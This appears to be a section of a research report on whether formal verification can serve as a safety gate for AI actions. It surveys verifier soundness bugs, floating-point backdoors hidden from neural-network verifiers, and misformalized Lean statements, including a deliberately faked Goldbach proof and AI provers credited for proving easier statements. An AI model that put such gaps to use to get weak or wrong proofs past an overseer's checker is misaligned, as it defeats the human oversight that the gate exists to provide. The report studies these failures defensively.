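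Recent searches still find bugs. *Once4All* (2025), which had a language model write the programs that generate test formulas, reports four soundness bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and six more in which a solver printed values that did not satisfy the formula. Of all the Z3 bugs it found, three had been there for over six years. In a six-month campaign, *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) produced 20 bug reports for each solver, and developers confirmed nearly all of them. Many fuzzing bugs are crashes, which do not lead to a false approval. The one soundness bug that the paper prints in full was also of a safer kind. Z3 answered "sat" to a formula involving a cosine and gave invalid values, which a user could have noticed by checking them. The four soundness bugs reported in 2025 do not show whether solvers have improved since 2020, because the studies tested different features with different amounts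 of effort.

Chip designers already use a verifier as something close to a safety gate. They write a function in C, build a circuit for it, and run a commercial equivalence checker to prove that the two agree. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), companies trust these checkers enough to sign off on hardware designs based on their results. But a fuzzer called Equifuzz found several bugs in the major checkers, including soundness bugs. The vendors have since confirmed and fixed them.

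### Planted counterexamples

Neural-network verifiers are harder to test because usually nobody knows the right answer. If one tool reports that a network is robust and no other tool finds a counterexample, the report may be correct or the counterexample may be hard to find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this problem by training networks to contain known errors. They trained each network to misclassify a chosen input close to a normal one while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept only the planted errors that strong attacks with 1,000 restarts failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and any verifier that reported one of these cases as safe had to be wrong.

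In one of its two modes, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs for 10 of the 206. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also gave false proofs for 10 in the corresponding mode. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in its code for average pooling, an operation that shrinks an image by averaging small patches of it. The code was written for patches that never overlap or leave gaps, and it computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. A 2023 version of Marabou, another verifier, gave 29 false proofs. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version of Marabou and the French tool PyRAT gave no false proofs, though neither could handle every network.

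The September bugs in Lean's kernel needed a deliberately constructed input, but the pooling bug could affect any honest engineer whose network used an ordinary layer and settings. Paulson's experience that soundness bugs never spoil real work comes from proof assistants, and there is little reason to expect the same of this kind of software.

The 2025 competition included 50 problems of the SoundnessBench type. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one, but CORA reported that it had proved 18 of them safe, and NeuralSAT reported 12. The strict scoring rule, which allowed no numerical tolerance, gave full points to both answers when the tools contradicted each other in this way. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, CORA's score on these 50 problems fell from 180 points to −2,700. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the same counterexample could produce different outputs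 on different hardware, so a violation on one machine might disappear on another.

For 2026 the organizers changed the rule so that a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and it can prove another tool wrong only if the network's output also breaks the requirement exactly on a fixed reference setup. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this makes verdicts on borderline cases reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems with one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58. The incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so these counts overstate the number of false proofs the organizers detected. They also leave out any false proof that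 no other tool refuted.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook team built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems and does not appear in the list of incorrect results. That is a better record than several tools that specialists have developed for years, but it is only a test result. Using a verifier built with an AI model to check a related model would also be unwise without a separate check on the verifier.

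### When a proof about real numbers fails on a computer

The competition's trouble with tolerances has a deeper cause. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the rest. In double precision, the standard 64-bit format, every whole number up to $2^{53}$ has an exact representation. Just above that, only every second one does, so $2^{53}+1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. The order of a sum then matters:

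$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1$$

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$, then subtracts $2^{53}$, and safety requires a result above zero. The true answer is 512. A careful verifier uses interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower bound that it rounds down and an upper bound that it rounds up. The ones sum to exactly 512, and the next sum, $2^{53}+512$, is even and so has an exact representation. After the subtraction both bounds are 512, so the proof is valid.

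Now suppose the network runs on a graphics card that adds the numbers in a different order, starting with $2^{53}$. Each of the 512 ones is then lost to rounding as it is added, so the final subtraction gives 0 and the safety property fails, although every step of the proof was correct. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still prove the same true statement about a different network from the one running.

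Szász and colleagues built neurons like this into a classifier of handwritten digits as switches for a hidden backdoor. One version got 98.11 percent of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another, running under PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11 percent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed them in batches of ten. The team then tried four types of backdoor on eight well-known verifiers, and every verifier missed at least two. (The hardest type never actually went off in the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.)

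Two earlier attacks, from 2021, were narrower. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the verifier's own optimizer, while Jia and Rinard's attack needed the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision. The optimizer attack exposes a checker error, because the verifier accepts a false statement about the network's mathematics. The newer backdoors are better classed as specification errors, because the verifier proves a true statement about the wrong object. "Floating-point unsoundness" therefore includes both kinds of error, and only the checker errors count as evidence against checkers.

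If the hardware always adds in one known order with known rounding, a verifier can close the gap by following the same order, which gives correct bounds. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can do this in general. Designers of a safety-critical system can give up some speed to use predictable hardware, or fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound.

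Rounding also affects certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant, a limit $L$ on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the correct label leads by a margin $m$, and that lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than $m/L$ can flip the label. Underestimating $L$ makes this certified distance too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that a common way of estimating $L$ approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. It also describes how Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a certifier of this type, found exploitable faults in the reference code for a method called GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of test images, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification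 Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents the first check of this kind that accounts for rounding in both the certifier and the running network.

### Getting back to a small checker

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI have a good reply to much of this. If the large verifier can output a proof of its result, a small program can check that proof, and the verifier becomes just another prover that nobody needs to trust.

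For linear constraints the reasons can be very short. Suppose the constraints are $Ax \le b$ and the verifier answers that no $x$ satisfies them all. It can support this with a list of multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$, one for each constraint, such that

$$\lambda^{\top}A = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda^{\top}b < 0$$

Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives $0 \le \lambda^{\top}b$, a contradiction. In the toy example, the gap shrinks by some distance $s$. The world model gives $s \le 35$, and a collision requires $-s \le -50$. With both multipliers equal to 1, the sum is $0 \le -15$, so no collision is possible. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these have no solution. The verifier can use approximate arithmetic to find them, because the checker can redo the sum in exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate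 Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time this check takes grows in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them.

Many neural networks consist of linear steps and neurons called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each ReLU has two linear cases. A certificate for such a network is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The number of branches can double every time the verifier splits another neuron into its two cases.

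Marabou can produce such proofs. Its built-in checker is not ideal because it is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. Researchers have since written a separate checker and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification.

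*PICID* (2025), named after a newer proof-producing verifier, shows the method working on real mistakes. The verifier writes proofs in Alethe, a format developed for SMT solvers, and an independent program, Carcara, checks them. Carcara rejected two of PICID's "unsat" proofs. In a third case, PICID wrongly returned "unsat" where Marabou had returned "sat". That proof had holes, meaning steps that Carcara could not check, but Carcara found nothing wrong with the rest. A gate that accepted only complete proofs would have stopped all three, while one that allowed holes might have let the third through.

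The added time looks bearable for small problems. Writing proofs in Alethe instead of Marabou's own format multiplied the average verification time for "unsat" answers by 1.18 to 1.6. Proof size is the greater difficulty. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the proofs as extremely large. Removing facts that the final argument does not need cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while adding 7 to 20 percent to the verification time.

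Certificates are scarcer for the methods that handle larger systems. Many verifiers use abstraction, meaning they simplify the network and then reason about the simpler version. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* reports that existing proof-producing verifiers did not support abstraction, and proposes the first method for proving that the simplification is sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that tools with probabilistic guarantees also lack proof certificates, and considers it close to infeasible to prove a mature neural-network verifier correct directly. The annual competition does not require proofs of "unsat" answers, though Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal.

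For moving systems, engineers can sometimes avoid computing all the reachable states by finding a different kind of safety certificate, a function of the system's state which shows that the system can never leave a safe region once it is inside. But someone still has to check that the function has the right properties at every state. In the competition benchmark cersyve, the functions are themselves neural networks, so checking them takes a neural-network verifier. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve correct and found counterexamples to the other six, while CORA lost points for one incorrect answer. The systems were easy, with two to six state variables.

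A designer who insists on complete certificates can therefore reduce the trusted base to something like a kernel, but only for a limited class of problems. The gate would approve no actions outside that class. Commercial pressure may therefore favour the larger, uncertified tools, which can approve more actions. Checker errors could then easily be the binding risk, however reliable Lean's kernel is.

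### Models that are too large to verify

Some critics think this discussion concerns networks too small to matter. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that a language model with a few billion parameters is already far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The speaker adds that treating the model's floating-point numbers as real numbers would make any conclusion irrelevant.

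The competition results support the point about size. The largest network in 2026 had 138 million parameters, and typical questions concern small changes to a single input. Even on six much smaller image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, including 14 percent of those for one classifier. Nobody has come close to proving a broad safety property of a frontier language model's weights.

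This objection is serious for proofs that an AI model is safe, but less serious for a gate that checks each proposed action, because the checker never has to examine the model. The size problem returns when a learned network is part of the system that the proof describes. If the car measures its gap with a camera and a neural network, the proof must either cover that network or assume a limit on its measurement error. Most engineers would probably choose the assumption, since it keeps the proof small enough for a simple checker. If the network's error then exceeds that limit, the fault is in the formal statement, and no checker will find it.

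## How often has a valid proof established the wrong mathematical statement?

Faults in formal statements are easiest to count in mathematics, because two mathematicians who read a theorem will nearly always agree on what it means. Theorems also don't have to account for physical conditions or human behavior. People who translate them into formal language still sometimes write down a different statement, an error called misformalization. If this happens often in mathematics, it probably happens at least as often when the informal requirement is something like "drive safely".

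### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

The crudest fault is a contradictory assumption. Paulson has described a refereed paper that assumed every $z$ is nonzero. Restricting a theorem to nonzero values is perfectly normal, but the restriction has to go in the right place:

$$\forall z.\ (z \neq 0 \rightarrow P(z)) \qquad\text{differs from}\qquad (\forall z.\ z \neq 0) \rightarrow \forall z.\ P(z)$$

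The statement on the left covers every nonzero $z$, while the one on the right assumes that zero does not exist. Because that assumption is false, the statement is true whatever $P$ is, and proving it establishes nothing about $P$. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning it is valid but the statement holds only because nothing can meet its assumptions.

A wrong definition can have the same effect and be harder to spot. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library from Google DeepMind with 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. One definition in the library was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $3x^2+x+5$. It required the coefficient of $x^i$ to be odd for every natural number $i$. But in Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every $i$, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. So no polynomial met the definition,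 and anybody could have proved any claim about all polynomials that did. The repaired version applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

A formal statement can differ from the intended one because of how subtraction is defined. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and $6-20=0$. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately used this to fake a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, the formal statement requires primes with $p+q-n=0$ instead of $p+q=n$, so the pair 3 and 3 works for every even $n$ from 6 upwards. Karazoupis tried 999,998 even numbers, and the pair had the right sum only for 6. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement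 as written.

A missing condition or edge case can do damage in either direction. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine at first glance:

$$\forall a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}.\ \ n \ge 3 \rightarrow a^n+b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. In a safety gate this mistake would be harmless, because the gate would stay closed. The statement left out an assumption, which makes a theorem stronger and often false. The sorting program that returned an empty list passed because its specification left out part of the conclusion, which makes a theorem weaker and often trivial.

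In the last type of error, the proof establishes a weaker theorem than the problem asked for, such as $\forall x \ge 0.\ P(x)$ instead of $\forall x.\ P(x)$. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that a widely used set of test problems contained this error, with nonnegative numbers substituted for all real numbers. The weaker theorem may be true and interesting, but it is a mistake to believe that its proof establishes the stronger one.

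### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model. They contain the largest collection of cases where the theorem proved is weaker than the one claimed. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those (13 percent) the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of the 38 or so is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a ring is at a point, and the conjecture says that it cannot be lower in a larger ring of a certain kind. The paper claims to prove this for every dimension, residue field and characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena calls that already an impressive achievement, but the full conjecture still depends on a written argument that no kernel has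 checked.

OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published Lean code with the papers, and Xena's impression is that it did so before some of the formalizations were complete. It would therefore be unfair to call these 38 cases OpenAI's errors, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper and concludes that the headline result is certain is making an error.

The other 250 or so may have problems as well. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the informal and formal versions in the release "diverge in subtle or significant ways". Its seven signatories are all experienced formalizers, but they give no count. Xena, however, sees no reason to expect further tests to fail, though it notes that nobody has yet done them systematically. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, which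 is some evidence in favour of Lean.

### Four questions, one of them for people

Before relying on a result "checked in Lean", Xena recommends testing whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the axioms it should, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

Computers can settle the last three, though they may need to be powerful. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The Xena post's writer ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic.

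Checking that a formal statement matches the intended one takes a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean. That person can often do it in a minute, as with the faulty version of Fermat above, but some statements are enormous. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena reports no known claim by anyone to have checked the ones that define the sporadic groups. Xena argues that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

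That argument covers only some errors. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a sloppy definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would only be weaker, and a proof would still go through. A successful proof is therefore evidence against a statement being too strong, but it doesn't rule out the statement being too weak, which is the error that matters for a safety gate.

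*The Footprint Moved* describes an audit in which a small website, Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind its own pages, which advertised machine-checked theorems. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files prove. The other two questions turned up only maintenance problems. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an extra standard axiom, although their files had not changed. The site has since fixed everything. The audit is tiny and the site was checking its own work, but it looked for both specification errors and checker errors in the same proofs.

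### When the proof matches the theorem but not the paper

Critics have raised a different complaint about OpenAI's most famous result, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the written paper. The Lean proof may therefore be valid while the published one contains an unnoticed mistake.

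This matters a great deal to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument, but it would matter much less to a safety gate, which needs only a valid proof of the right statement. The statement here looks fairly trustworthy. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took it from the DeepMind library and changed only things like imports and notation, so people had written and reviewed it before the proof arrived.

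Bastounis and colleagues also measure how hard it is to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, using a number called the Solvability Complexity Index. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve, has index 1. Resolving the ambiguities has an infinite index, so no AI translator can be faithful to every possible text. This is a worst-case result and does not imply that any particular specification is hard to get right. An engineer who finds a requirement ambiguous can ask its author what it means.

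### An Erdős problem that was too easy

Sometimes the text that people are translating is itself wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which have become a favourite target for AI provers. Number 728 in the standard catalogue is about factorials. In its literal form it gives positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $C$ and asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$, with $a$ and $b$ both larger than $\varepsilon n$, such that

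$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)! \qquad\text{and}\qquad a+b > n + C\log n$$

The problem has a trivial solution. Setting $a$ and $b$ both equal to $n$ makes both sides of the divisibility condition $n!\,n!$, so the condition holds. The sum $a+b$ is then $2n$, which is larger than $n+C\log n$ for large enough $n$. This settles the question for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

The intended question was about sums that exceed $n$ by only a little, on the scale of $\log n$. The source text left out the upper limit that says so, and also the requirement that $\varepsilon$ be small. The corrected version in the DeepMind library picks a second number $C'$ larger than $C$ and adds the condition

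$$a+b < n + C'\log n$$

With that limit in place, setting $a=b=n$ fails for large $n$, because $2n$ is far above the limit, and the problem is no longer trivial. A prover that solved the earlier version would have produced a valid proof but no new mathematics.

A proof of a flawed formal statement can still prove the intended one. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption. The AI prover Aristotle proved this version without using the assumption, so its proof also established the intended statement, but someone had to inspect the proof to find this out.

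Contributors to the DeepMind library have fixed 291 misformalizations so far, and *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause. In 140 cases the formalizer misrepresented the text, for example by dropping a stated hypothesis. In another 103 the formalizer misunderstood how Lean represents something, such as subtraction. Nine were slips of syntax, such as a misplaced bracket. In the remaining 39, or 13 percent, the informal text relied on an unstated convention, had changed as people copied it, or, in problem 728, could not have been what its author meant. More skill with Lean would have prevented most of the 291 misformalizations, but not these 39.

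### Audits of benchmark problems

Counts of repaired errors do not give an error rate, since nobody knows how many errors remain. Two audits come closer to giving one. In the larger audit, Ospanov and colleagues checked by hand all 488 competition problems in miniF2F, which researchers have used for years to compare AI provers. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements.

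The errors made statements too easy about ten times as often as they made them impossible to prove, which is more worrying than the number of errors. Only 16 of the formal statements were impossible to prove, while 88 were simplified versions of the original problem and another 81 were what the team calls excessively simplified, with a significantly altered goal. Those 169 easier statements make up 35 percent of the benchmark.

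Goedel-V2, the strongest prover in the study, solved 73 of the 81 excessively simplified problems in their original form and 55 after the team restored their difficulty. An older system, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 47 to 17. Dozens of the older system's successes had been valid proofs of the wrong statements, which the usual scoring method counted in full.

The DeepMind library did much better. Its maintainers audited a sample of 100 statements, drawn from everything except the open problems, and found 14 unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than the real claim. The maintainers call 14 percent a lower bound. The sample also included 43 simple statements that test or support definitions, and these are presumably easier to get right than research problems.

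The library's procedures probably explain part of the gap between 35 percent and 3 percent. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and AI provers regularly try to prove the statements to check whether any are too easy. But the two teams defined a weakened statement differently, and the maintainers were assessing their own work, so the true gap may be smaller.

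### Translation by machine

People wrote most of the statements in those audits, but AI models increasingly translate mathematical statements from English into Lean, and their published accuracy figures have been much too high. Herald, an AI translator from 2025, had a reported accuracy of 97 percent on miniF2F. That figure came from a language model that translated each Lean statement back into English and compared it with the original. When Lean experts working with Ospanov and colleagues read Herald's output, they put its accuracy at about 66 percent. The gap was smaller for a newer translator, Kimina, with the automated judge passing 98 percent of its translations and the experts about 89 percent.

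Some of this gap comes from how the team counted. Each translator had up to 128 attempts at every problem, and the experts looked only at the first attempt that compiled. With a single attempt, the automated judge approved fewer translations than the experts did. On one half of the benchmark, going from one attempt to 128 raised the judge's approval rate for Herald from 50 to 97.5 percent but the experts' rate only from 55 to 63 percent, so most of the apparent improvement was false approvals.

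Ospanov and colleagues then connected translators to provers and scored the whole chain. The best pairing, Kimina with Goedel-V2, produced accepted proofs for 77.5 percent of the problems in miniF2F's test half. The score fell to 49.2 percent when the team gave no credit for excessively simplified problems, so more than a third of the accepted proofs had established the wrong statement. Experts had already filtered out unfaithful translations, so most of these errors must have come from the benchmark's informal wording, which often differed from the original competition problem. After the team corrected the wording, the same pairing scored 74.2 percent without the stricter rule and 69.7 percent with it, and the share of wrong statements among accepted proofs fell to 6 percent.

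Models have improved a lot since 2025, and today's translators probably make fewer mistakes than Herald did. Human readers still have to confirm a low error rate, at least until automated judges are much better than the one in this study.

### Against the kernel's record

| Collection | Items examined | Mismatches found | Weaker or easier than intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI results with Lean code | about 290 | about 38 lack the main theorem | No breakdown |
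| miniF2F problems | 488 | more than half | 169 |
| DeepMind library sample | 100 | at least 14 | 3 |
| Artificial Wasteland's Lean files | 26 | 13 overstated claims | 13 |

The corresponding number for kernel faults is very small. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which de Moura traced to a missing check in Lean's kernel, appears to be the only AI-assisted proof of a named result known to have been accepted because of such a fault. The proofs of False that AI searches found in 2026 were presented as bug reports, not as mathematical results.

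In another incident, in April 2025, a Lean user noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover, were false. The fault was in a search command, not the kernel, though the incident looks like a kernel failure. Niels Voss explained in a thread that Rute (2025) opened, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, that a bug in an old version of Lean could make the command fail and then silently mark the goal as assumed. The proof's list of axioms would have shown the assumption, so the third of Xena's four tests would have caught it.

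In these figures, mismatched statements outnumber kernel failures by hundreds to one, but the ratio is less informative than it seems because the counts come from different populations. Each audit of statements covered a definite collection, whereas nobody knows how many AI proofs Lean's kernel has accepted, so the single Collatz case can't be converted into a failure rate. That case was also a deliberate attack, while nearly all the mismatches were accidents or, in OpenAI's case, unfinished work. The ratio might be very different if all the provers were trying to cheat.

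Undetected faults are missing from both sides, and hidden mismatches between formal and intended statements probably outnumber hidden kernel failures. Anyone can run an old proof through a new kernel overnight, but checking a statement takes an expert's time. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thought it very hard for an average referee to make sure that a Lean theorem is the same as the one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. He suggested setting that problem aside and starting with famous conjectures, where many people can agree on one formal version. However, rerunning proofs would not reveal a fault shared by every kernel.

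Lean has also become less likely to accept an invalid proof since the summer. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels, including con-leche, the first written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. To guard against bugs in Lean's compiler, Breitner also had an AI translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A single command now checks a project with all of the kernels, although de Moura says this does not yet scale to the very largest projects. None of this protects against a wrong statement, as Karazoupis's Goldbach trick showed in December.

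A fairer comparison, and a fairly easy one, would be to run all 290 of OpenAI's Lean results through the current set of kernels. If every proof passed, the usual statistical rule for zero failures in $n$ trials would put the rate of detectable kernel failures below about $3/290$, or 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That rate could be compared with the 13 percent of the same results whose Lean code lacks the main theorem.

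Even a fair comparison would not carry over directly to a safety gate. The gate's owner fixes the statement in advance, so a prover cannot submit Corollary 5.4 when the full theorem is required. Most of OpenAI's 38 mismatches could not have happened there. The benchmark audits are a closer match, because people wrote those statements before any prover saw them. Between 3 and 35 percent of those statements were too weak.

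The risk then depends largely on how often someone writes a new specification. Reviewers can spend years looking for faults in one fixed specification, but if an AI translates every new instruction into a new specification, each translation can introduce an error. If the translator is right 99 times out of 100 and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong specification in a hundred instructions is about 63 percent.

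## When formally verified software failed, where was the fault?

The proofs behind a safety gate would be about systems that run and can break, unlike theorems in pure mathematics. The closest existing evidence comes from formally verified software, meaning programs with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a specification. Some of these programs have failed anyway, and researchers have tested several thoroughly enough to show where the faults were.

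### What the tests could not break

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can put a bug into a program that had none. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a proof in Rocq that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers.

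The testing tool Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler's version gives a different answer from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. The comparison only works if every test program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of code whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. Over three years, the Csmith team reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two compilers they tested most. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

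Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert, but none in its middle end, the part that optimizes a program and that CompCert's developers had proved correct. They found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which their testing tool, Csmith, could no longer find a wrong translation, despite about six CPU-years of searching.

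Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a protocol keeps the copies consistent when messages go missing or a server crashes. The researchers read the code and ran it while a test program duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false error messages. In more than eight months of work they found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs. The public bug trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs from one year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

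AI agents wrote and verified a more recent program, lean-zip, which compresses and decompresses files. One of its main theorems, proved in Lean, says that decompression exactly reverses compression for any file $x$ smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x)) = x$$

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip, a verified reimplementation of the C library zlib. The property proved about lean-zip would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes anything smaller. The tester used Claude to look for bugs, first removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 attack files by hand based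 on known flaws in zlib. It found no memory faults in the verified code.

The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for proofs than the other two. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without theorems, and fuzzers like these mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they could easily miss a wrong output.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified parts hold up so well because a bug gets through only if the code has a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a fault that hides it, and two accidental mistakes rarely match in this way. The good results are therefore evidence for the specifications as well as the checkers, at least when honest developers wrote both the code and the specification.

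Some engineers now rely on this record. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert in a control platform for nuclear safety, and cites testing that found CompCert's bug rate to be orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. The platform's developers use no CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

### Faults around the proof

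That precaution makes sense, because the wrong translations that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert came mostly from code without a proof. Six were in the front end, which prepares the source text for the verified part. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false because the front end had mishandled the signs of the numbers. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of this code.

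The back end had similar trouble. CompCert's verified part produces a list of instructions, and unverified code then expands some of them and prints the result as text. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a bug in the expansion of a memory-copying command that produced wrong code on four processor families without any warning. Another bug printed the inputs to a combined multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. The proof did not rule out either bug because it covers compilation only up to the list of instructions.

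In the three distributed systems, 11 of the 16 bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's shim erased the previous saved copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Verdi could also crash when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

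Both of the bugs in the lean-zip test began with a ZIP file of only 156 bytes. A ZIP file's header states how large its contents are, and lean-zip's archive parser believed whatever the header stated. If the header claimed several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The parser had no theorems at all. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory. To hold $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24+n$, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at $2^{64}$. A header claiming the largest possible size, $n = 2^{64}-1$, therefore gave

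$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into that space. Lean's 14 April release note (2026) reports a fix that turns this kind of overflow into an out-of-memory error.

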